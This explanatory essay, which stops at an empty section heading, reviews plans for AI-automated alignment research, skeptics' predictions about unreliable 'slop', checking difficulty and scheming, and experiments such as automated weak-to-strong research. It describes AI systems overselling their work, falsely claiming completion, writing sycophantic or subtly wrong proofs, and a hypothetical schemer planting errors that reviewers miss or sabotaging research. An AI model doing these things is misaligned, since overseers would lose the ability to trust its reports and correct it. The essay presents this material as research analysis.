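# Predictions that AI-made alignment research would be unreliable or impossible to check, and how they have fared

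## The plan to have AI do alignment research, and three predictions against it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. It is needed because developers train a model on large amounts of data and computing power and then study the result, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The model may behave well in situations that training covered and badly in others. Alignment researchers therefore build tests that tempt a model to lie or cheat, train models with a deliberate flaw to see whether their methods find it, and look for traces of a model's aims in its internal computations. They also debate how much the results reveal about stronger models that nobody has built yet.

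AI companies now plan to have AI do much of the work of alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the reasoning in a 2025 essay. Working out how to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely could take an enormous amount of difficult work, and it might have to happen fast. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work moves at the pace of a few human researchers, safety work falls behind.

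The forecasts of how little time there is come mostly from the AI companies, which have a stake in the subject but also the closest view of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

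### How the plan developed

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave the plan its best-known early form in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). The title borrows a software term for the smallest version of a product that is already useful. Leike thought people might be unable to find a complete solution to alignment, so he proposed the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to align more capable systems. He thought the field had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them. With such a system, a company could make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power.

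Leike's proposal needed a way to pick the good ideas out of the hundred, or million, that a model might generate, and he relied on the view that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet, and it would not have to reveal everything it knew so long as it was sometimes helpful. Leike also named a serious downside, which is that a system that can do alignment research may be close to one that speeds up AI progress in general, because much alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research.

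The training method he expected to build on was reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns to predict text. People then compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks. The developer then adjusts the language model over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The judge is now usually an AI that evaluates a model's actions against a written specification or something similar, according to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. Whether the judge is a person or an AI, the model is trained on the judge's opinion of its work. The model improves when that opinion reflects the work's quality, but if the judge repeatedly makes the same mistake, the model learns to produce work that benefits from it.

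OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. The announcement conceded that training from human feedback would not carry over to superintelligence, since people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it in large numbers. To align this first researcher, the team planned to have other AI systems help people judge hard tasks, to search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internals, and to deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. The team gave itself four years. The interviewer in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summed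 up the plan as building a trustworthy human-level researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders had left, and Leike moved to Anthropic, where his team studies how to align an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company wrote that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Pachocki included building this researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" in the first of OpenAI's three priorities.

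Anthropic has already run agents that propose and test alignment methods by themselves, on problems with a numerical score. In an account of one such experiment, Anthropic wrote that it might want Claude to align its own stronger successors directly, once Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers. Anthropic has also said that one of its greatest uncertainties is whether and how alignment would be solved if AI came to build its successors without human help.

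Google DeepMind's position is less clear. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that their safety team works on aligning current and near-future models partly because these may soon drive AI research. They did not set out a plan to hand alignment research over to those models.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). That seems a fair description of the OpenAI post, which gives a month for the automated researcher but no comparable target for the alignment problems it should have solved. The post also doesn't say how anyone would know they were solved.

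The fullest public description of the plan comes from its critics. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe three steps. First, the developer builds agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirms that they are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Second, it uses those agents to gather evidence about each new generation of agents, automating more of the research as it goes. Third, once agents outperform people at every relevant task, it gives them the main responsibility for the research. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, a single estimate of how likely the next system is to be safe. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys that system, which then helps to assess the one after it.

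Carlsmith treats full hand-off to AI as a separate decision from the basic plan. AI could do alignment research as well as top human experts while people kept checking its work. He argues that this is worth trying because if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build this less advanced research system and have its help with the rest. They might also manage to build it even if they couldn't do the whole job alone.

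### Which parts of the work are easy to judge

Much of the dispute depends on how people can tell good alignment research from bad, which varies greatly by task. Bowkis and colleagues, borrowing a distinction from Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

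A task can be fuzzy and still easy to judge. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down exact rules for doing so. Alignment research is harder to check when it involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. For example, if a model passes a large set of honesty tests, someone must still decide how strongly this suggests that a more capable model would be honest in situations too dangerous to stage as a trial. There is no answer key for that question, and a wrong answer may look as reasonable as the right one.

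Work on making AI more capable meets this difficulty less often, because a developer can train a model, run it on a benchmark and see whether the score rose. Some alignment problems can be checked in a similar way. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment the company chose because it had a single objective measure of success, but says that most alignment problems are nowhere near as neat. Even a task that seems well defined can require judgement. For example, an agent that searches automatically for bad behaviour in another model has to decide what to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous result.

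Carlsmith instead distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. Empirical research makes claims that experiments can test. He thinks most of it resembles ordinary science, in which researchers run an experiment, form a hypothesis to explain the result, and test its further predictions. Conceptual research makes claims that neither experiments nor formal proof can do much to check, so people have to judge the arguments by thinking them through. Examples include research agendas, accounts of dangers that nobody can yet reproduce in a laboratory, and the overall argument that a new system is safe to use. Conceptual work can become empirical as ways of testing it improve. For example, early proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems were conceptual when they appeared, but researchers have since tested many of them.

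The crisp-to-fuzzy spectrum applies to tasks and Carlsmith's line applies to claims, so they don't divide research in the same way. An empirical project usually includes some fuzzy work, even if only in interpreting its results. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating empirical research, and his strategy is to do a huge amount of it first to find out how far AI can be trusted with the conceptual work that remains.

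### The three predictions

Skeptics of the plan have made three predictions against it. The prediction about quality, put in a form that the evidence can test, is that *when AI does alignment research that nobody can score automatically, most of its output will look sound at first reading but be wrong or empty, without any intent to deceive.* Such output is usually called slop. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is the main proponent of this view. His posts concern the first AI systems able to take over much of the research, which people would then rely on to prepare for superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues hold a weaker version. They expect systematic errors that reviewers miss, but don't predict that most of the output will be bad. Their view covers agents that are not scheming, at every stage from today's models up to superintelligence.

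The two versions differ in what would count as evidence against them. If experts examined a large sample of AI-made research on fuzzy questions and found most of it correct, that would be strong evidence against Wentworth's prediction for AI of that level. It would not refute the weaker version, because a few undetected errors in critical places could still make a dangerous system look safe. Both versions would gain support if AI-made work passed ordinary review but then failed a much longer review, or failed when someone else repeated it, more often than comparable human work does. High scores on crisp tasks are weak evidence either way, because scoring those tasks filters out wrong answers.

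If people could easily recognise slop, it would only be a nuisance. A separate prediction about checking is therefore important: *checking whether a piece of alignment research is correct will take about as much skill and effort as producing it.* Wentworth argued for this in the discussion of Leike's 2022 post. Leike holds the opposite view, and claimed in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that academic research in general, including alignment research, is easier to check than to do.

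This prediction is mainly about the subject matter, so it applies to research by humans and by AI of any level, and researchers can partly test it using current models and human papers. The best evidence would come from work whose faults the experimenter already knows, for instance because they were planted. If reviewers find the faults in a small fraction of the time the research took, without also rejecting sound work, the prediction fails for that kind of work. It gains support if reviewers have to more or less redo the research to find the faults, or if well-informed experts still disagree after long study. Good results on today's papers would not settle the question for superintelligence, whose alignment may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

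The remaining prediction is that *an AI capable enough to supply the research needed to align superintelligence will withhold or corrupt that research unless it is already aligned.* Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the alignment problem. On this view the plan is circular, because it needs an aligned AI to work out how to align AI. Supporters of the plan grant part of the premise. Leike called for a "sufficiently aligned" system, and the version Bowkis and colleagues describe cannot start unless its first agents are free of scheming. The two sides disagree about how much alignment is enough, and whether developers can achieve it with present methods before they need the AI's help.

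The prediction concerns AI that is at least as good as the best human researchers and could do the hardest parts of the work. It gives no measurable threshold for that level, so it is the hardest of the three to test. Evidence for it would be models that do other research well but quietly spoil or hold back safety research, and do so more as they become more capable. Evidence against it would be a model with known alignment failures that still produces alignment methods which outsiders confirm and which work on stronger successors. If a current model did this, it would show that imperfectly aligned AI can be useful, which matters for the plan, but Yudkowsky could consistently reply that the model is too weak to be the kind he meant.

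## The argument that AI would produce plausible but wrong research

Wentworth argued mainly in two posts that AI would produce plausible but wrong research. The earlier post is about why people who ask an AI for alignment research would have trouble getting what they need. The later one describes what an AI company would do with the research it got.

### The client who cannot judge the work

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) compares people who would hand alignment research to an AI to the client in a comedy sketch called "The Expert". The client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who want an AI's help because they can't solve alignment themselves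 may, for the same reason, not know what to ask for or whether their request makes sense.

The argument begins with the difficulty of choosing an expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who observed that people without good taste can't hire a great designer, because they can't tell which designers are great. People using an AI face a similar problem when they choose which behaviour to bring out of the model. A language model can imitate many kinds of writer, including confident people who are wrong. Someone who can't tell expert writing on alignment from confident nonsense can't reliably prompt a model for the expert kind or reward it in training.

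The client can also misunderstand the answer, and even an honest answer can be worthless. Wentworth gives a crude example in which a user asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of the plan it has just proposed. The model predicts what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects its internal computations and correctly reports that it is doing only this and isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. None of them notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan would work. Wentworth guessed that at least 30% of the people who favour outsourcing alignment would catch this particular mistake, but he expected real ones to be subtler.

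Finally, the client doesn't notice that the job has failed. Engineers usually make progress by trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, but that fails if nobody can see that anything broke. The argument depends mostly on this premise, because a client who notices failures can eventually recover from choosing a poor expert or wording a request badly.

Wentworth's evidence for this prediction comes partly from consumer products. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he wrote that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. One reader replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed good design decisions. Even if Wentworth is right about the products, a refrigerator with hidden flaws still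 keeps food cold. His example therefore supports something close to the weaker version of the prediction, that delegated work often contains errors the buyer misses, but it doesn't suggest that most of the work is useless.

One objection to the analogy is that people often hire experts in fields they haven't mastered. No chief executive could design every part of a phone or an airliner. Wentworth accepts that this often works, but he thinks it usually works for reasons that wouldn't help with AI-made alignment research: the buyer could have done the work personally, the product is standardised, or other experts keep the field honest, as doctors do for patients who are easily fooled by placebos. He expects a poor result when a non-expert orders something custom-made, and gives the example of an uncle who paid for a simple app to keep track of customers and got a mess.

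But the uncle could tell that his app was slow and buggy. Outsiders can check the results of many difficult projects. Nobody needed to understand rocketry to see that astronauts had landed on the Moon, and people who could never have designed a vaccine can learn from a trial that it works. So a client doesn't need the expert's knowledge if they understand a test for the result, or for each part of it. No such test exists yet for aligning superintelligence. The analogy therefore holds only for the parts of alignment research that people can't make checkable, and people still disagree about how large those parts are.

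A later review, published with the 2023 post, made a more general objection. The reviewer argued that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so even a client who knows less than the expert can get some value from the expert's help. If this were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. The reviewer still thought Wentworth's warning applied to a reckless company, which might consult its AI about alignment and then follow the reckless plans it suggested.

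Wentworth treats the client's ignorance as a matter of degree. He considered whether better software could help, as a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever once stopped pilots from confusing it with the flap lever. He objected that the designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, and so must already be an expert or work with one. He mainly advised people who hope to delegate alignment to learn as much as they can about aligning AI much smarter than people, because the more they understand, the more errors they can catch. In 2024 he still thought there was a significant chance that AI would successfully do most alignment work, though he didn't expect it to usually work.

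### How an honest company adopts a wrong solution

The 2025 post, *The Case Against AI Control Research*, attacks a neighbouring field, AI control, which studies safety measures that would prevent a catastrophe even if a powerful AI were misaligned and trying to get around them. Wentworth argued that control researchers were working on a small part of the danger. He used a simplified model with two stages. In the first, companies have AI of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research. In the second, they have superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has already solved some hard technical problems. He thinks the early AI is unlikely to cause the catastrophe itself, and that the main danger at that stage is that it will appear to have solved those problems when it hasn't.

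In Wentworth's story, a company notices that its new AI can speed up alignment research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align superintelligence. The AI produces slop, which looks fine at first. The team can't test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking the disaster it is meant to prevent, and the team has experience only with weaker systems, so it doesn't see the flaw. The company sincerely believes it has a solution, puts the proposal into practice, lets the AI improve itself further, and discovers the mistake too late or never. Wentworth calls this the median way everyone dies, and says he got it by extrapolating from how the major AI companies behave today.

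He added several variants. In one, a sycophantic AI finds clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. In another, a researcher asks the AI to attack its own proposal or prove the proposal safe. The AI returns arguments that sound good but contain a fatal gap, because an argument that persuades these particular researchers is easier to find than a solution to the problem. Someone may also inspect the AI, correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, and wrongly take this as a reason to trust its proposals. Or a researcher may invent a test to separate real solutions from slop, but the test measures something else.

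The variant about self-criticism matters most for the companies' plan, which relies on AI to help people check AI. This variant depends on the assumption that persuasive wrong proposals are much easier to find than correct ones. Wentworth gives reasons to expect this but does not measure how often an AI critic misses a serious flaw, or how much a critic trained separately from the proposer would help.

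Some of Wentworth's variants would be just as disastrous if the AI's research were excellent, so they are no evidence for the prediction about slop. Company leaders might never ask the alignment team for a solution, or might want the team only for appearances, or a large organisation might implement a simplified version that doesn't work. A commenter objected that these are failures of leadership, which no technical research can fix. Wentworth replied, perhaps rightly, that good technical understanding makes a field easier for managers and regulators to handle, as it has in electrical engineering.

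Wentworth thinks that adding more stages between today's AI and superintelligence doesn't remove the problem, because each generation would have to get the next one to do real alignment work. Bowkis and colleagues also think a company could wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI is safe even if no AI is scheming.

One reader, who was still using the post a year later to think about research priorities, thought it underrated the chance that evidence produced by AI would lead companies to slow down. Systems stronger than the early ones but short of superintelligence might show convincingly that racing to superintelligence is dangerous. The criticism seems fair, because showing that a proposal fails can be much easier than finding one that works. An AI that couldn't solve the alignment problem might still be able to stop a company from wrongly believing that the problem was solved.

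### Why training might favour convincing errors

In the comments on the 2025 post, Wentworth gave a reason to expect slop from an AI capable of better work. He argued that when research is hard to verify, the people or models grading it have systematic and predictable biases, and output that plays to those biases can outscore output that is actually good.

Suppose graders mark research proposals out of ten. A sound proposal that contradicts their views gets a six, and a weaker proposal that agrees with them gets a seven. Training on these marks moves the model towards the weaker proposal. Random grading mistakes would roughly cancel out over thousands of proposals, and the model would still learn to do better research. A consistent bias wouldn't cancel out, so the model would in effect receive marks for quality plus marks for fitting the bias. When fitting the bias is easier than improving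 quality, the model can gain more by learning to fit the bias, whether or not it is aware of doing so.

A commenter doubted this last point, arguing that an AI at least as good at alignment research as the commenter should be well aware when it was writing slop. Wentworth replied that a language model might be able to produce excellent research in response to one prompt but, given another, imitate what less competent people would write, without considering what a better researcher would say. He also claimed that trying to avoid such failures wouldn't earn the model a higher reward. This is too strong as a general claim, because graders catch some errors and training rewards a model for avoiding those. The claim does hold for errors that graders consistently miss.

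This problem also limits what a simple consistency check can do. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the main proponents of AI control, considered an AI that might occasionally lie about a numerical question that would take a person eight hours to answer. He suggested asking for its reasoning, then running it again on a reworded version of the question, since even a very clever liar would struggle to give matching explanations for the same wrong answer. Wentworth objected that an AI can give matching wrong answers without any effort. If human experts share a mistaken belief and training has rewarded the model for agreeing with them, it will make the same mistake however the question is worded.

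In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), alignment researcher Abram Demski described convincing errors in proofs that language models wrote for his research, which covers mathematical questions such as when one agent can justifiably trust another. The proofs looked plausible, but on close reading one of the steps assumed what he wanted to prove. This surprised him because he thought a model familiar with published mathematics should find valid steps fairly easy to write, so a model attempting a proof beyond its ability should produce valid steps that never reached the conclusion. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he needed longer to find the holes in proofs by OpenAI's o1. He concluded that the models strongly tended to give convincing answers rather than correct ones when the two conflicted, though he wasn't sure why.

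This is one researcher's experience with models that are now old, and it no longer holds up well in mathematics, where AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026 with proofs that computers checked. Demski had himself mentioned that he could ask a model for a machine-checkable proof and count it as a failure if the model couldn't supply one. Nobody can apply that test to an argument about how a superintelligence would behave.

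A more recent observation fits Wentworth's account better. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reported that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger or harder tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. Biased grading would produce this pattern, but so would the tasks' greater difficulty. Separating the two explanations would require comparing equally difficult tasks that differ only in how easily people can check them.

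### Whether slop is just weak AI

One of Demski's readers thought the whole idea was confused, because an AI that produces slop is just an AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety proposals only sound good, the reader argued, its ideas for improving itself should too, and the company in Wentworth's story would never get to superintelligence by using them.

Demski answered that the two kinds of idea get different feedback. A company can quickly test whether a change makes an AI more capable, and discard it if it doesn't. Long-term effects are harder to check, and the harmful ideas are those that pass the quick test but cause problems later. He compared this to watching a developer try a new AI programming tool. The developer at first thought it was like magic, but over several hours found that it worked well mainly on the sort of simple example people try first. Demski expects future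 tools to take months or years to disappoint people in the same way.

He also pictured AI abilities as a landscape with cliffs, where a system does very well on a wide range of tasks and then suddenly fails on tasks only slightly further out. People test it on tasks it does well and assume it will be just as good at the ones beyond them. This improves on Wentworth's version because it explains how one AI could be good at making AI more powerful and bad at keeping it safe. The important factor is how soon a mistake shows up, and some safety mistakes show up quickly while some mistakes in other research don't.

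The same reader also objected that if a company is going to build superintelligence regardless, the outcome is the same whether an early AI fails to solve alignment by producing slop or honestly says it doesn't know how. This objection is harder to answer. Demski agreed that his position depends to some extent on an honest "I don't know" being much better than convincing slop. That is a claim about how AI companies would react to bad news, so studying the models can't settle it.

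Demski's proposed remedy was to make models more "coherent". A coherent model would apply what it knows consistently across contexts, correct its mistakes instead of defending them, recognise the limits of its knowledge, and take its values into account even during unrelated work such as programming. His critics pointed out that a dangerous AI would need the same abilities, so the research might bring superintelligence closer without leaving any more time to prepare. Demski also expected it to speed up AI in general. He still thought it could be worthwhile, since the companies were racing ahead anyway and would make fewer mistakes with less sloppy systems.

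### Breakthroughs elsewhere, slop in alignment

Another commenter on the 2025 post suggested that if AI systems had solved old puzzles in physics or biology and made surprising predictions that turned out to be true, people would surely know that these systems could produce more than slop. Wentworth replied with his sharpest prediction, that AIs would make checkable breakthroughs in other fields and still produce slop in alignment.

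He gave two reasons besides the biased graders. First, problems that are hard to verify differ systematically from those that are easy to verify, so nobody should be very surprised if skill at one kind failed to carry over to the other. Second, he thought the pattern was already visible in early 2025, when AI was most impressive in mathematics and programming competitions, where checking is easiest. However, his best guess was that strong AI was still about one major change of method away, comparable to the invention of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and he thought extrapolating from current AI across such a change made much less sense.

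The part about breakthroughs has come true in mathematics. This doesn't favour Wentworth much over his opponents, because their dispute is about the slop, and people who expect research skill to carry over to alignment also expected AI to become good at mathematics.

The prediction about quality doesn't apply to alignment problems that have a scored test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that used such tests to train models, and succeeded in reducing known faults such as deception and sycophancy. This result doesn't refute the prediction, but the prediction applies to less of alignment research each time researchers find a good test for another problem. Wentworth would probably doubt many of those tests, since one of his versions of the argument involves a researcher who measures the wrong thing.

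### Whether truth-seeking can carry over

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, replied to Wentworth and Yudkowsky in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He summarised their worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that if people train an AI on research they can't do themselves, it will repeat their bad ideas back to them. He answered that people don't need to know the right conclusions, as long as they can recognise when an AI is taking sensible steps towards better ones. He compared the people grading the AI to the sweepers in curling, who keep the stone gliding in the right direction but don't place it on the target.

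Developers would give AI agents research questions and grade how they went about answering them, for example whether they changed their minds appropriately in response to evidence and identified the important uncertainties. To keep the graders' opinions from affecting the grades, developers would choose questions on which the graders had no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. They would train several agents under slightly different conditions. When the company faced an important decision, such as whether to deploy a new model, these agents would do the equivalent of many months of research and debate and give a combined answer. Clymer thought a company should defer to the agents if their conclusions were better than those people would otherwise reach, even if the advice wasn't perfect.

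He proposed testing this by withholding knowledge from training. Developers could, for instance, leave out everything after 2020 and see whether the agents made better forecasts than people and rediscovered the main results in various fields, including the alignment research of 2020 to 2025. This is valuable because it turns a disagreement about generalisation into an experiment. The alignment part has a weakness, though, because someone has to decide which results the agents should have found, and would naturally choose those that alignment researchers already accept. An agent that had learned the field's shared mistakes could do well on such a test.

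Clymer's method also depends on the agents doing their work mostly in earnest, as human employees do, and continuing to do so as the research gets harder. It fails if they are egregiously misaligned, for instance because they are trying to get the highest possible score or to gain power. He suggested that varied agents could watch each other for signs of drift, and he found it plausible that without further work they would be egregiously sycophantic. In an earlier post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he had argued that detecting an AI that only pretends to be aligned is more tractable than handling a huge jump from familiar tasks to new ones. So his reply to the slop argument works only if developers can solve much of the problem behind Yudkowsky's prediction.

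Critics thought Clymer had divided the possibilities too neatly. One wrote that there is a lot of messy ground between honest effort and plotting, and that agents trained to look well behaved will look that way wherever they fall. Clymer answered that people are messy in the same way, yet human institutions tend to correct their mistakes over time. The critic replied that AI goals could go wrong in far stranger ways than human ones, so experience with people was a poor guide. Another commenter said Clymer had misunderstood "slop", which means work with faults so subtle that it is hard to tell from good work, not just bad work. Clymer replied that training would teach agents to find subtle faults to the extent that people could identify them. Such agents may also find faults that people can't identify, or they may learn to look only for the kinds their graders notice, and neither side had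 evidence about which would happen.

Much of this argument doesn't apply if people supply the ideas and AI systems only carry out the tasks. One participant in the discussion guessed that AI systems able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but without any interesting ideas of their own, could speed up safety work five to ten times if they were cheap and fast enough. A critic replied that building the deep understanding alignment requires doesn't consist mostly of such tasks, and that researchers often need to know the details of an experiment to learn from it.

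### Whether scheming deserves more weight

Shlegeris called the 2025 post a reasonable account of the limits of AI control, but found it very unconvincing as an argument for giving control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. To him, it seemed good under almost any assumptions to prevent a scheming AI from escaping or from sabotaging research on a massive scale. He acknowledged that he hadn't justified in detail any figure for how important scheming is.

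Wentworth thought that estimates of 2% to 20% for the chance of an early AI scheming successfully were sensible, but that most of the danger was elsewhere. Eight months later he wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but never argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

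A reader put invented numbers on the two-stage model, giving early AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% chance if humanity gets that far. The chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk to 5%, the chance of survival rises to 0.95%. If the same money spent on alignment cuts the later risk from 99% to 98%, it rises to 1.8%. The reader disagreed with Wentworth and concluded that both were well worth funding, but in this example the alignment money adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival. The reader had assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it goes to. Under that assumption, the money always helps more at the more dangerous stage, so the calculation can't show which stage is more dangerous.

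Shlegeris thought slop would probably be much harder to deal with if the AIs were also scheming. A schemer that knew which errors its reviewers tend to miss could make those errors on purpose, and they would look like honest mistakes. Wentworth agreed that his argument assumed early AIs wouldn't scheme enough, or competently enough, for scheming to be the main problem. So errors in AI-made research don't by themselves show that Wentworth is right about their cause.

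### Which premises are empirical

Researchers can already test several of Wentworth's premises. They can measure whether graders of research share consistent biases, and whether models trained on their marks learn to exploit those biases. They can plant faults in work to help estimate whether the client would notice a failure. They can also compare models' performance on similar tasks whose results are easier or harder for people to check, which would give evidence about both Wentworth's prediction and Clymer's reply.

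Wentworth's premises about AI companies are also empirical, but harder to test in advance. How a company responds when its own safety evidence turns out to be wrong is some indication of whether it would adopt a false solution, but less of what it would do if superintelligence seemed within reach. The premise that nobody can safely try out an alignment method on a real superintelligence follows from the stakes, and experiments on weaker systems can't change it. His claim that slop accounts for more of the danger than scheming is a judgement about the future, and no experiment on current models could measure it directly.

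Today's models are also easier to review than the AI in Wentworth's story would be. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, and need AI help mainly because there is so much of it. If reviewers already miss serious errors, that strongly supports Wentworth's argument, while a good record would be weaker evidence against it.

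## What AI agents have achieved on alignment problems that can be scored

OpenAI tried a small version of automated alignment research in May 2023, two months before it announced the Superalignment team. The experiment was in interpretability, the part of alignment research that works out what the components of a neural network do. Researchers can study only a few components by hand, so in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 of them. A neuron is a small unit that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model reads.

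GPT-4 read text excerpts and one neuron's activations, and wrote a short explanation of what made the neuron respond. The researchers then gave GPT-4 only the explanation and asked it to predict the neuron's activations. The explanation's score depended on how closely the predictions matched the real activations, with 1 as a perfect match. Most explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

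Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked whether the high-scoring explanations were true. If GPT-4 is right that a neuron responds to the names of months, for example, the neuron should respond to every month and nothing else, and altering its activation should change what the model does with months. The researchers found that even the best-scoring explanations had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied.

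This is a small case of AI-made alignment research that looked right but was wrong, even though it was scored automatically. An explanation can fit the excerpts in a test and still be wrong about other text. But outside researchers found the problem within months because they could design and run a stricter test.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April 2026 Anthropic published a much more ambitious experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike. AI agents worked on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as if it had trained on correct labels, instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

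They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (fully supervised student's score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the student would get 80% if it trained on correct labels. If training on the teacher's labels brings the student to 75%, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, and the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

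The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, two open models from Alibaba. They have about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. In two other tasks, it had to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct and whether a piece of code was correct.

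Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. Each had its own workspace, and they shared findings on a forum and code in a common store. They could submit a student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting training examples. Beyond that, the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and decided what to try next on their own.

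Two of the authors had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour. In the invented example above, the student would get 64.6% of its answers right at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% at 0.97.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked, so they could choose methods by their scores on the same test that produced the 0.97. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made it more like a validation set, the data researchers use to pick a method, than a final test. Still, these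 advantages seem unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

Most of the agents' methods were easy to follow. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached 0.68. Another, which reached 0.78, estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, partly by comparing it with the student's own guess, then trained the student on the corrected labels and repeated the process. A few ideas seemed alien to the researchers, but they wrote, without reporting timings, that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing such solutions would have. If they are right, this counts against the prediction about checking, at least for methods that come with a test score.

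Methods that compare the teacher's labels with the student's guesses in effect let the student overrule its teacher. A person supervising a smarter AI would want that if the AI were honest and better informed. But it would be a poor safeguard against an AI that, unlike the Qwen student, had a reason to mislead.

In preliminary runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any results came in. The agents then made much less progress, partly because the ideas were too alike and partly because many sounded principled but didn't work. Agents that came up with ideas as they went along could abandon a bad one after the first disappointing results. The unsound ideas were of the kind Wentworth described, though they did little harm here because an experiment soon exposed them.

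### How far the methods carried over

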